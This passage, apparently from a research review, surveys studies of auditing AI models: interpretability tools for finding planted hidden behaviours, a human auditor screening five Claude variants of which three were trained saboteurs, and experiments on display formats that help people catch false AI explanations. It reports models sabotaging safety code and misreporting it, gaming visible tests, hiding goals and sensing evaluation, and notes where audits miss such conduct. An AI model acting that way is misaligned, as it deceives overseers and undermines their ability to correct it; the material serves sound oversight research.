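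| Tool added to ordinary chat | Runs that identified the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Many unfinished texts for the model to continue, written by a second AI | 58.0% |
| Many prompts that make the model write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Many prompts that supply the start of the model's answer | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations held by another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

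The three best tools don't use the model's internals. The five that do, such as SAEs and activation oracles, raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, which had learned from documents and had the milder training against confessing. On models with the stronger training, they lowered it by 3 to 4 points.

Accounts of internals made a large difference in some cases. With chat alone, the agent identified one model's opposition to AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs. It succeeded 8 times with SAE labels and 14 times with an activation oracle. However, it succeeded 15 times with prompts that supplied the start of the model's answer, so it didn't need to look inside the model.

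Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without the agent by having an AI judge decide whether a tool's output contained enough information to identify the behaviour. Tools that did well on this test often failed to help the agent, partly because the agent barely used them. One tool let the agent give the model unfinished texts to continue, but in two thirds of the runs the agent never did so. The version in the table worked better partly because a second AI wrote the texts for the agent.

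The agent also misunderstood accurate evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the tests it could see. The active features included one for "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications", which was a good clue, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code. Another model grew steadily more enthusiastic during a conversation. The other agent's summaries described this directly, yet the auditing agent mistook it for sycophancy.

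Some tools produced false leads. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have, and agents wasted time investigating these. Summaries from the other auditing agent helped agents find what the summaries covered, but made them worse at finding what they would otherwise have noticed by themselves. Agents that read the summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and in half of these runs they used their questions to test ideas from the summaries, such as whether the model wanted to preserve itself. They found a tendency to defer to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, but found a hidden concern for animal welfare in 37 of 64, down from 60.

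A report could easily narrow a human auditor's search in the same way. But Haiku 4.5 is a small model by current standards, and people or stronger agents might make better use of good evidence. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that as agents improve, they may need less help with their tools. False leads may also do more harm in real audits than these results indicate, since AuditBench doesn't penalize wrong guesses.

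### Predicting the effect of an edit

Karvonen and colleagues tested the tools on behaviours that nobody had planted. They built a system called CHIVE, in which an AI agent looks for surprising responses in a model's conversations and then edits the prompts to find the cause. For example, when Google's Gemma-3-27B explained a program containing the function randomNum(max, min), it wrongly implied in 26 of 30 responses that "max" was the upper limit of the function's output. After the agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in only 1 of 30 responses, so the original names had caused the error.

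A second agent, the predictor, read the original conversation and a proposed edit, and estimated the chance that the edit would change the behaviour. In some runs it could also consult one of three tools up to five times. The evaluation used 1,294 edits. About half had changed how often the behaviour occurred by at least 50 percentage points, and the rest by no more than 15.

Each score in the table is the chance that the predictor rated a randomly chosen edit that mattered above a randomly chosen edit that didn't. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect predictor would score 1.

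| Predictor | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With NLA | With SAE labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any predictor, and the NLA and SAE made Gemini's predictions significantly worse. Karvonen and colleagues also tried allowing more tool calls, studying a different model, and having Claude Fable 5 optimize the instructions and settings overnight, but none of these changes improved the results.

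The tools did influence the predictors' answers. With the NLA, Opus changed its answer on 16% of the edits that mattered and 10% of those that didn't. More than four fifths of these changes were towards predicting no effect. Its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on the edits that mattered and rose from 74% to 81% on those that didn't, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

These figures give Opus's sensitivity and criterion if a hit is defined as a correct prediction that an edit would matter. Sensitivity (d′) barely changed, from 1.26 to 1.21, while the criterion (c) rose from 0.02 to 0.27. The NLA readings made Opus less likely to predict that an edit would matter, but no better at telling which edits did.

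The readings usually mentioned both the part of the prompt that the edit changed and the behaviour, but almost never connected them. Another AI judge looked for explicit statements that one caused the other, and found them for only 3 of 479 edits that mattered (0.6%). Checking the readings at every token, not just those Opus had chosen, raised this to 1.2%. Vaguer hints were much more common, but Opus could already get nearly all of that information from the conversation.

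Reasoning from what the NLA readings leave out could help or hurt a predictor, and in one earlier run it helped. Gemma had recommended a model called MiniLM for building a chatbot, although MiniLM can't write text. The predictor had to judge whether Gemma would change its recommendation if the user added that the chatbot must reply in natural language. The difference between models that can write and models that can't never appeared in the NLA readings, so the predictor thought the edit was less likely to change the recommendation, and it was right.

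In the other example, a user asked for a script based on the headline "Gilligans Island Star Gave The Crew More Than Expected". Gemma wrote about the star's secret charity work, but not when the researchers changed "Crew" to "Fans". The NLA reading at "Crew" didn't mention charity, so the predictor again answered that the edit wouldn't matter, and this time it was wrong. In both cases, it treated a missing mention as evidence that the edit would have no effect. This is a poor inference because NLA readings leave out a lot, and it may explain why most of the changed answers were towards "no effect".

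A reading can also mislead by suggesting a plausible but false explanation. In one case, Gemma had to look up information about the streaming site Twitch and chose a channel called "xqc", though the user hadn't named one. It had copied the name from the default settings of an unrelated tool. The NLA readings were about famous streamers, and xQc is one, so the predictor concluded that Gemma had come up with the name itself and that changing the default wouldn't affect its choice. Without the readings, the predictor had noticed that the name appeared only in those settings and answered correctly.

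### Why the two kinds of test disagree

Karvonen and colleagues think planted behaviours are easier to find because the training leaves unusual traces. A reading that mentions reward models during an omelette recipe is obviously out of place, and an auditor who notices it has most of the answer. With natural behaviours, the cause is often an ordinary detail of the prompt, such as a parameter's name. A reading that mentions this detail doesn't stand out, and the auditor still has to work out whether the detail caused the behaviour.

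The tests also involve different tasks. In an auditing game, the auditor has to come up with an explanation, and a single strange phrase can suggest one. CHIVE's predictor is given an explanation and has to judge whether it is right. It also has the full conversation, which is already informative, so a tool has less to add.

CHIVE doesn't let predictors change the prompt or the activations, because they could then find the answer by experiment. Real auditors can run such experiments, and the release audits relied on them. An NLA could therefore help auditors think of experiments even if it doesn't help them predict the results.

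Auditors most need accounts of internals when no simple experiment would settle the question, such as whether a model refused a request because it suspected, without saying so, that it was being tested. Karvonen and colleagues consider their result a bad sign for these cases. The result may be less bad for detecting the suspicion, which would stand out in a reading if the prompt didn't mention a test. But an auditor would still have to decide whether the suspicion caused the refusal, and the readings almost never included that kind of connection.

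Not all planted behaviours are easy to find. In AuditBench, tools for reading internals helped uncover behaviours planted by one kind of training but slightly hurt with others, and nobody knows which kind is most like a hidden goal that arises by accident.

### One auditor, five models

In a January 2026 experiment by Treutlein and colleagues, a human auditor relied on an auditing agent's reports rather than on readings of activations. The experiment copied Anthropic's usual pre-release checks on a smaller scale. It used five versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extra knowledge of Anthropic's internal work, three of them saboteurs. To make the saboteurs, the researchers told a model to sabotage Anthropic, recorded what it did, and trained new models on the records without the instruction. One saboteur learned from a model told to do as much damage as possible, and the other two from a model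 told to be subtle. None were trained to hide from an audit.

The auditing agent generated about 2,100 conversations from about 700 instructions, scored each conversation for various kinds of bad behaviour and averaged the scores for each model. The auditor was Samuel Bowman, a researcher who does a similar job in Anthropic's real audits. He had two hours, which is less than four seconds per conversation if he had tried to read them all.

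The agent's reports flagged only one saboteur, the model trained to do the most damage. In one conversation, a user asked that model to fix a crashing program that monitors AI outputs for signs of danger. The model stopped the crash by making the program search for nothing, then reported that it had "simplified the risk detector". The two subtler saboteurs had also sabotaged work and written openly about wanting to, but their average scores were no worse than those of the harmless models.

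The averages failed because the harmless models also behaved badly quite often, much more than the released Sonnet 4.5. A few extreme cases hardly affect an average. If *n* of a model's *N* conversations show sabotage, they raise its average score by

*n* × (score for sabotage − average of the other scores) / *N*

In an invented example, 20 of 2,000 conversations show blatant sabotage and score 10, while the rest average 3. Those 20 raise the overall average by only 0.07, but sorting the conversations by score puts them at or near the top. The agent's written reports obscured the sabotage in much the same way as the average does, because many of the conversations they covered showed less serious misbehaviour.

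Bowman found many incriminating examples among the conversations with high scores for bizarre behaviour. He put the chance of sabotage above 97% for each of the three saboteurs and below 50% for each harmless model. One of the harmless models had written a clearly false report while acting as a monitor, but he found no other clear examples. Going back to the conversations helped him catch the saboteurs and avoid a false accusation, though he still relied on the agent's scores to choose which conversations to read.

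Someone guessing at random would classify all five models correctly one time in 32. Bowman's result is stronger evidence than those odds suggest, because he found several examples of open sabotage by each saboteur. But it is one expert's result in one game, and Treutlein and colleagues didn't test how well he would have done with only the report, or how well other auditors would have done with the same conversations. Even he missed some evidence. When researchers gave one saboteur the words "The next time I'm deployed" to complete, it wrote that it planned to sabotage Anthropic.

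The saboteurs were also easier to catch than a careful saboteur would be. They sometimes sabotaged work unrelated to Anthropic, which gave the agent more chances to see it, and a model that recognized the audit might have behaved well throughout. Reading individual conversations would help less against a model that did only slightly worse work than it could, because each failure would look like an honest mistake. An auditor would have to compare the model's average performance across many tasks, and Treutlein and colleagues haven't seen their auditing agents do this effectively.

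## Which formats help readers reject a false explanation?

Samuel Bowman caught Anthropic's saboteurs by going back to the conversations behind an agent's reports. Auditors don't have time to do that for every text, so a format that made errors easier to notice would help. Researchers have tried adding counterarguments, confidence scores and search results, and having people answer before they see the AI's answer.

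A useful format has to make readers better at telling false explanations from true ones (their sensitivity, or d′), not just more suspicious. In nearly all of these experiments, lay people judged an AI's answers to questions rather than explanations of its internal workings.

### Arguments for and against

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested five formats on 125 high-school graduates, 25 per format. Each person judged the correctness of eight answers by the AI model DeepSeek R1 to maths, physics and chemistry problems from a highly competitive Indian engineering entrance exam. Half the answers were wrong. Most participants couldn't solve the problems themselves, so they had to rely on what was on the screen. They earned 25 cents for each correct judgement.

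One group saw only R1's answer. The others also saw its full reasoning trace, a summary of the trace, an argument for the answer, or arguments for and against it. A different model wrote the arguments afterwards.

The paper calls traces and one-sided arguments "persuasive but not informative", but its own figures support only part of this. They include precision (the share of accepted answers that were right) and recall (the share of right answers that people accepted). Because half the answers were wrong,

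share of wrong answers accepted = recall × (1 − precision) / precision

For one-sided arguments, this is 0.75 × 0.438 / 0.562, or about 58%. In the table, a hit again means rejecting a wrong answer, and a higher criterion (c) means more reluctance to reject.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 0.19 | 0.18 |
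| Reasoning trace | 76% | 55% | 0.57 | 0.42 |
| Summary of the trace | 65% | 52% | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| Argument for | 75% | 58% | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 0.54 | 0.19 |

One-sided arguments raised acceptance of right answers by 14 points and of wrong answers by 5. The arguments therefore seem to have given readers some information about which answers were right, as well as making them more accepting overall. This may be because an argument for a wrong answer has to contain a mistake, which readers sometimes notice. People who read the full trace were as accurate as those who read two-sided arguments.

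Two-sided arguments stand out because people who read them were better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones (higher d′) than people who got no explanation. Both groups accepted about 57% of answers, and their response bias (c) was almost the same. An auditor would prefer this to the one-sided result if accepting a false account is worse for her than doubting a true one.

With 25 people per format, though, these results are weak evidence. Each d′ rests on about 200 judgements and has a standard error of roughly 0.18, so the difference between two of them has a standard error of about 0.25. The gain from two-sided arguments (0.35) is only 1.4 standard errors, and their lead over one-sided arguments (0.08) is about a third of one. Chance could explain both, as well as the fall in wrong answers accepted from 53% to 47%. The rise in c with one-sided arguments is better supported, at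 about two standard errors. These figures are optimistic because they treat each person's eight judgements as independent. Detecting a gain of 0.35 four times out of five would take about 100 people per format.

The quality of the arguments may matter as much as their number. In one example, R1 had solved an integral correctly, and the argument against its answer was that a symmetry rule "might be misapplied" and that someone might forget a factor of a half. These doubts could be raised about almost any solution to the problem. If a model raised equally vague doubts about every feature label, they would not help an auditor tell which labels were false.

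Participants said that 83% of one-sided arguments helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, compared with 72% of two-sided arguments, 64% of summaries and 56.5% of full traces. They also accepted wrong answers most often when shown one-sided arguments. These arguments couldn't have shown how R1 reached its answer, because the model that wrote them saw only the problem and the answer.

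People accepted 87% of the answers when they found the trace helpful and 36% when they found it unhelpful, but they judged more answers correctly when they found it unhelpful (67% versus 56%). A confusing trace may be a useful warning sign that a tidy summary could remove.

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested two-sided arguments on 192 people and found an effect closer to general suspicion. Each person answered four difficult questions about law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language, first alone and then again after chatting with an older OpenAI model. They knew the model was usually right, and its own answer was right on three of the four questions. Half of the participants read the model's arguments for both possible answers before the chat.

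On average, chatting multiplied the odds people gave the model's answer by about five without the arguments (e^1.60) and about three with them (e^1.07). People who had read the arguments were more accurate when the model was wrong. But the arguments didn't make them significantly more selective about when to move towards the model, and the difference in overall accuracy, 73% against 69%, wasn't significant either. The model alone scored 75%. People spent about seven minutes on each question, which would be a long time for an auditor with hundreds of labels to read.

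The conversations suggest what helped in the 72 cases where someone answered correctly although the model's original answer was wrong. In 20 of these, the model changed its answer and argued for the right one. In another 40, the person drew out a contradiction, pieced the answer together from several questions, or both.

### Debate and critiques

In a debate, two AI models argue for opposite answers and respond to each other before a judge decides. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 507 people on little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Judges chose between a true and a false statement, read up to 600 words of debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

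Debate raised judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Other judges questioned a single AI that argued for the true statement half the time and the false one otherwise, and their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. Judges can't score higher on this task just by being suspicious, because rejecting one statement means accepting the other, so accuracy is a fairly clean measure of sensitivity. A score of 57.6% corresponds to a low d′ of about 0.27.

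The two groups also differed in accuracy at the start. Judges who begin at 41% would tend to move towards 50% if the unsure ones guessed again, so the debate may not have caused the whole gain. The final scores differ by 9 points, which could be due to chance with 80 to 90 people in each group. Results from a third group make a real benefit more believable. Its members read a debate and then discussed the question with other people. Their accuracy rose from 52% to 63% after the debate and didn't rise further after the discussion, though the gain wasn't significant after correction for multiple tests.

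*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found a similar advantage for debate when people judged claims about COVID-19. Their final judgements correlated with the truth at 0.41 after a debate and 0.20 after hearing a single AI advocate. The benefit was greatest for people who already held mainstream scientific views.

Carro and colleagues recount that in earlier studies, debate beat a single advocate when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. Without such an advantage, debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer directly. An auditor is like the judge who can't see the text, because she can't read an activation. But nobody can quote an activation to her in words she could check at a glance, the way a debater can quote a hidden text to a judge.

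Debate may not help AI auditors in the same way. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance.

A simpler approach is to have one model point out flaws in another's work. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) cites OpenAI's CriticGPT, which outperformed individual people at this task. But people working with CriticGPT did no better than CriticGPT alone. A model that reports more real flaws also tends to invent more, so a reader who trusts such a model will reject more true explanations.

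### Answering first

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three ways to make people think before following an AI. They analysed data from 199 online workers who looked at photographs of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with something similar in flavour. A simulated AI picked the right ingredient 75% of the time and gave reasons for its suggested replacements. Some people saw its suggestion immediately. Others first had to give their own answer, wait 30 seconds, or click a button. They found no significant differences between these three conditions and pooled them, so the results don't isolate the effect of answering first.

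When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, the delays reduced the share of people who followed it from 64% to 48%, and raised the share who picked the right one from 8% to 27%. Of the people who had no AI, 49% picked the right ingredient for these meals. But across all meals, the delays barely changed accuracy, which was 56% without them and 57% with them. This implies that accuracy fell from about 72% to 67% when the AI was right.

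Based on these figures, sensitivity (d′) rose from roughly 0.2 to 0.5, while the response criterion (c) fell from about 0.5 to 0.2. People seem to have become both more discerning and more willing to disagree, though the calculation relies on rounded averages.

People found the AI more complicated to use with the delays. Their trust in it and willingness to use it again fell slightly, but not significantly. Among people who said they enjoy hard thinking, trust and willingness to reuse it did fall significantly, even though the delays helped this group at least as much as the rest. Auditors probably resemble this group, so they may dislike a format that helps them.

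Answering before seeing the AI's advice isn't always enough. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) had all 400 participants answer alone before they saw advice from GPT-4o. The tasks were law-school admission questions and estimates of how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in a jar. Some participants saw the advice unchanged. Others saw it with a warning to check it, with uncertain words highlighted, or without its final answer, which they had to work out themselves.

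The warning, the hidden answer and the highlighting all reduced overreliance, but people also made less use of good advice. Only the warning made people better at deciding when to follow the AI, and only on the law-school questions. Hiding the answer made people better at sticking to their own judgement when they should, but they took significantly longer. Highlighting had the least effect on reliance and lowered people's opinion of the advice. People also tended to gain more confidence after deciding wrongly whether to follow the AI than after deciding correctly.

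An auditor can often guess why a model behaved as it did. Writing down those guesses before she opens an agent's report might keep the report from narrowing her search, the way summaries narrowed the agents' searches in AuditBench.

### Stated uncertainty

An AI can also express doubt. *I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 404 people who answered medical questions. When the AI's answers included first-person hedges like the one in the title, people agreed with the AI less often and answered more accurately. Hedging every answer might prompt people to check, but it wouldn't help them tell which answers were wrong. Hedges can raise sensitivity directly only if they appear more often on wrong answers than on right ones.

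Numerical uncertainty scores have worked less well. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), 192 graduates each judged an AI's answers to eight medical questions. Half the answers were wrong, and participants could open links or search the web. One group saw a single uncertainty score for each answer, another saw a diagram with a score for each argument for or against the answer, and a third saw uncertain words shaded red. The table gives estimated acceptance rates, with d′ and c calculated from them.

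| Uncertainty shown for | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 83% | 52% | 0.90 | 0.49 |
| The whole answer | 77% | 55% | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| Each argument | 82% | 52% | 0.87 | 0.48 |
| Each word | 89% | 57% | 1.02 | 0.69 |

None of the displays made people significantly better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Shading the words made people significantly more likely to agree with the AI overall, when a warning should make them less likely to. Perhaps the unshaded words looked safe. A word's shade also reflected how likely the AI was to choose that word, and this probability can be low in a true claim that could be phrased several ways and high in a false one.

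People who saw the diagram opened fewer links and searched the web less often. The paper suggests that the diagram may have let them judge the answer's reliability without looking elsewhere. They did about as well as people who saw no uncertainty scores, so the diagram may only have saved them time. But one participant said they didn't check because the AI had summarized "all key information", and an auditor who felt the same about a false explanation would miss the error.

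A confidence score may be more useful for choosing what people should check than for guiding their verdicts. Jain and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, built an AI that checked facts in 1,918 sentences written by Gemini. It judged each sentence 50 times, and its confidence was the share of attempts that gave the most common verdict. The AI was 87.7% accurate, and the majority verdict of several human raters was 80.6% accurate. When people decided the 280 sentences on which the AI was least confident and the AI decided the rest, overall accuracy rose to 89.3%. When raters saw the AI's verdict and confidence on these 280 sentences, they relied on the AI too much.

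This only works if the model's confidence is lower when it is wrong. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) warns that a model can repeat a mistake across many attempts and so appear confident. The paper also found that rewording a request for a confidence score could change the score enough to move an answer across a cut-off. It recommends using confidence as a reason to check an answer by other means, not as evidence that the answer is true.

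### Evidence and search results

Giving people something to compare with the AI's answer has produced some of the best results. In *Catch Me if You Search*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2025) showed each of 560 people nine answers from language models. Three were true, three contained a minor error and three contained a major one. Some people saw only the answers, some also saw the top three Google results for the question, and some had to run a search themselves. Everyone rated each answer's accuracy from 1 to 5, and at the end rated the AI itself.

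| Help with checking | True answers | Minor error | Major error | Rating of the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.98 | 3.66 | 3.01 | 3.55 |
| Google results shown | 3.99 | 3.37 | 2.65 | 3.34 |
| Own search | 4.16 | 3.42 | 2.63 | 3.33 |

Search results lowered people's ratings of wrong answers but not of true ones, so people hadn't just become more suspicious overall. The gap between ratings of true answers and those with a major error was 0.97 points without help, 1.34 with search results on screen, and 1.53 when people searched for themselves. Searching took more effort, but only the people who did it rated true answers higher than the group without help, and they were the most confident in those ratings. Answers with minor errors still scored above the middle of the scale.

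Both kinds of search help made users like the AI less, probably because users found more of its mistakes. A company that chose its display based on user satisfaction would have dropped the search results.

About 91% of the search results that people saw contained a correct answer, which made checking fairly easy. Searching can mislead people when correct answers are harder to find. In a second study by Recchia and colleagues, people became more confident in an AI's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong. Citations can also increase trust even when they do little to support an answer, according to *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026). The Theta experiment largely avoided this risk because its links were mostly accurate.

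An auditor usually has nothing like Google for a claim about an activation.

Jain and colleagues tested which parts of an AI fact-checker's work people should see. One group of raters had no help, and nine others saw different combinations of search results, quotations from web pages, and the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence. Their main comparison used the 280 difficult sentences, on which the AI was right only about 60% of the time.

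Only search results with selected quotations significantly improved accuracy, from 69.3% to 73.3%. Raters, who did not see the AI's verdict, did better than those without help when it was right (79.3% compared with 71.3%) and no worse when it was wrong (64.0% compared with 61.5%). If agreement with the verdict counts as acceptance, sensitivity (d′) rose from about 0.85 to 1.18, while bias toward acceptance (c) rose only from 0.13 to 0.23. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to about 85% when the AI was right, but when it was wrong, raters were significantly less accurate than those without help.

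Another group saw two complete outputs that argued for opposite verdicts, much like a one-round debate. This format neither helped raters when the AI was right nor hurt them when it was wrong. Jain's team suspects raters may have ignored both sides.

The evidence for quotations is weaker than it first looks, because when nine formats are compared, one could easily do well by luck. The researchers then collected more ratings with quotations, and combining these with the AI's verdicts raised accuracy on all the sentences from 89.3% to 91.3%. But the 89.3% came from the first round, and many of the raters who saw quotations this time could have taken part in earlier rounds, so practice may explain some of the gain.

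Raters improved with practice. In a later round with the same pool, those working without help scored 82.7% on the full set of sentences, up from 75.1% in the first round. Quotations no longer helped raters on the difficult sentences, and the full output with verdict and confidence made them significantly less accurate than they were alone.

Auditors are also practised readers, so a display that helps newcomers could be useless or harmful to them. But auditors may need evidence beside the text for longer than fact-checkers do, because the raters could get better at finding evidence on the web with practice, while an auditor will always need a tool to read an activation.

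## How can accounts of internals be shown so that auditors can check them?

Quotations helped fact-checkers by letting them compare a sentence with its source. Auditors can't do that with most claims about an activation, so a display has to give them something else, such as a sign of how reliable each claim is or a quick way to test it. Researchers have tested most of these ideas without human users, usually by checking whether a score is higher for true claims than for false ones. Of the displays below, only DECODE seems to have a published evaluation with human users, and it included three people.

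### Recurrence and deletion

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs that would distinguish true claims from confabulations in the readings of their natural language autoencoder (NLA). They generated a reading at each of the last ten tokens of a text, and an AI judge split the final reading into claims and checked them against the text. Claims that also appeared in the readings at earlier tokens were more often true.

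One likely reason is that neighbouring activations have a lot in common, while an invented detail can change from one reading to the next. The reading that got Jonn Hart's real name wrong gave three different names in a few lines. But an NLA can also repeat a mistake, and a thought the model has only just formed can't appear in earlier readings.

Recurrence is more useful for some claims than for others. If true claims recur r times as often as false ones, then

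odds that a recurring claim is true = r × odds before looking at recurrence

Suppose a true claim is three times as likely to recur as a false one (an invented figure). The text supported about 64% of the NLA's claims about themes, so a recurring theme would be right about 84% of the time. It supported only 24% of specific details, so a recurring detail would be right about 49% of the time. A display that marked both as "recurring" would make the detail look much more reliable than it is.

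The other sign comes from deleting one claim and seeing how much worse the reconstruction of the activation gets:

rise in error = error(reading without the claim) − error(whole reading)

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting a true claim raised the reconstruction error more, on average, than deleting a false one. Deleting a false claim related to the text also raised it more than deleting an unrelated one. Individual results were so noisy that they call the reconstructor "only a weak per-claim verifier". Repetition probably adds to the problem, because deleting one of a reading's five mentions of rabbits removes little information.

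A large rise in error also doesn't show that a claim matters to what the model does. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) found that reconstructing activations better did not necessarily reconstruct behaviour better.

Researchers have tested both signs only on machines, and only with claims about the input text. Nobody knows whether recurring claims about a model's plans or beliefs are more often true.

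### How confident is an activation oracle?

A display could also show how confident an activation oracle is in each of its answers. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) compared five ways to measure this confidence. The study used models trained to hint at a secret word without writing it, and four oracles had to name the word from those models' activations. Each method produced 6,000 answers per oracle, covering 20 words, 100 prompts and three wordings of the question.

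The simplest method is to ask the oracle to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. Another is to look up the probability it assigned to the word it wrote. The researchers also had it rate its confidence using five fixed labels and took the probability it assigned to "very high". A fourth method asks the same question twenty times, with some randomness, and counts how often the most common answer comes up. The last method, forced choice, compares the probabilities of all 20 candidate words and picks the highest, instead of letting the oracle write freely.

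A confidence score is calibrated if answers with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. To measure this, the researchers sorted answers into ten bins by confidence and calculated the expected calibration error (ECE):

ECE = sum over bins of (share of answers in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|

A method can have a perfect ECE of 0 and still be useless. If an oracle is right 41% of the time, a display that shows "41%" beside every answer is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help an auditor decide which answers to doubt. The researchers therefore also measured AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. The table gives the range across the four oracles.

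| Source of the confidence score | Answers that were right | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number written by the oracle | 22–43% | 0.56–0.78 | 0.40–0.53 |
| Probability of the label "very high" | 22–43% | 0.07–0.43 | 0.64–0.81 |
| Probability of the written answer | 22–43% | 0.04–0.26 | 0.67–0.91 |
| Agreement among twenty answers | 22–43% | 0.06–0.18 | 0.72–0.89 |
| Forced choice among 20 words | 53–65% | 0.08–0.13 | 0.92–0.96 |

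An oracle's stated confidence is a poor guide to whether its answer is right. One oracle gave its confidence as 100 almost every time, and another was on average more confident when it was wrong. In one pair of answers about the secret word "blue", an oracle reported 100% confidence in both the right answer and the wrong one. Measuring confidence by agreement among twenty answers instead gave 75% for the right answer and 10% for the wrong one.

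Agreement between an oracle's answers depends on how much randomness the researchers allow. With very little, the oracle will repeat itself whether it is right or wrong. The researchers found that five secret words with known answers were enough to choose a good setting. An auditor who doesn't know what she is looking for has no such examples, but she can still use agreement to decide which answers to check first.

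Forced choice works best, but the list of options must include the correct answer. If a model's real goal isn't on the auditor's list, the probabilities of the listed goals still add up to 100%, and a wrong one could easily look likely. Some questions have a natural list of options. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) asks an oracle whether a model believes it is in "evaluation or in deployment", then swaps the two options and averages the results, in case the oracle is biased towards one position.

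Even with the best scores, some confident answers are wrong. With forced choice, at least 90% of the most confident half of the answers were right, so up to 300 of the top 3,000 could still be wrong.

Another option is to show only the answers that an oracle gives consistently. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, asked for each secret word ten times and kept the answer if at least eight of the responses matched. This raised accuracy from 46.6% to 94.3%, but kept only 19.4% of the items. Out of 1,000 items, an auditor would see about 183 right answers and 11 wrong ones, and the filter would hide roughly 280 other right answers.

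Bauer and colleagues also found that some oracles answer "No" to almost any yes/no question. On one test of whether a model was flattering its user, an oracle was right only half the time, but the gap between its probabilities for "Yes" and "No" separated flattering from non-flattering cases well (AUROC 0.83). An auditor would learn much more from comparing that gap across many cases than from the oracle's answers alone.

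All these results come from machines, mostly on a task with one-word answers. Nobody has tested whether auditors who see the scores make better judgements.

### Making a claim easier to check

Even with a confidence score, an auditor has to take a claim on trust. People in the maze experiments caught more errors when checking took less effort, which suggests designing the display to make checking easier.

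A display could split a reading into separate claims and put the evidence beside each. Lek and colleagues already use this method to measure how often readings are wrong. Their AI judge labels each claim as supported, contradicted or unsupported, and must quote the source text exactly when it chooses "supported" or "contradicted". An auditor could check such a quotation in seconds. But the label "unsupported" would be misleading for a correct claim about a plan that the text doesn't mention. Researchers have used this method to score NLAs but don't seem to have tested it as a display for auditors.

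*Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes an interface that shows each feature label with its score and its contribution to the detector's decision. It also highlights the words that activate the feature, with darker shading for stronger activity. The highlighting would quickly expose a feature labeled "coffee" that is active on "coffin", though no published experiment seems to have tested whether people notice such errors.

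Highlighting can also mark the wrong words. In *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, much of an intervention's influence on a model's reasoning came through the question and filler words, and less came through the meaningful words of the response. An auditor who saw only meaningful words highlighted might too readily believe she had found the cause.

A report by an auditing agent could link each claim to the conversations behind it, though this format is untested. Samuel Bowman caught the saboteurs by going back to those conversations, but he had to use scores to choose which ones to read. Links might save time, but they wouldn't help auditors find evidence that the agent left out of its report.

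An explanation can also include a test for the auditor to run. Karvonen and colleagues trained models on explanations such as the one for Gemma's programming error, which ends by suggesting that the reader rename the parameters and see whether the error goes away. Their system runs 5 to 15 such experiments for about $1 to $2 in total, so a display could offer a button that runs the test. The researchers evaluated this only with machines. NLA readings almost never state a cause, so the auditor or another model would first have to turn a reading into a prediction. Karvonen and colleagues also warn that many of their explanations are probably incomplete or partly wrong, although they measured each edit's effect on behaviour.

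Showing auditors that two methods agree gives them limited assurance, because a reading can match a second method and still have its details wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found strong agreement between NLA readings and the active features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), but the readings were often more specific. For example, a feature for historical records would fit a reading that named the wrong chronicle. Disagreement may be more informative, but it can be rare. In one of Dingeto's artificial tests, every claim that a confident probe contradicted was false, but the probe contradicted only 27 of 733 false claims. The absence of a contradiction was therefore almost no evidence that a claim was true.

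Two methods can also agree because neither distinguishes between two explanations. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) raises this problem for readings about evaluation. These readings tended to become less common when researchers made test prompts more realistic, and became more common when researchers steered the model's activations towards test awareness. Šekrst and Geld accept that something in the model tracks the difference, but it might only represent how artificial the prompt looks, which would produce the same results without any belief about being tested.

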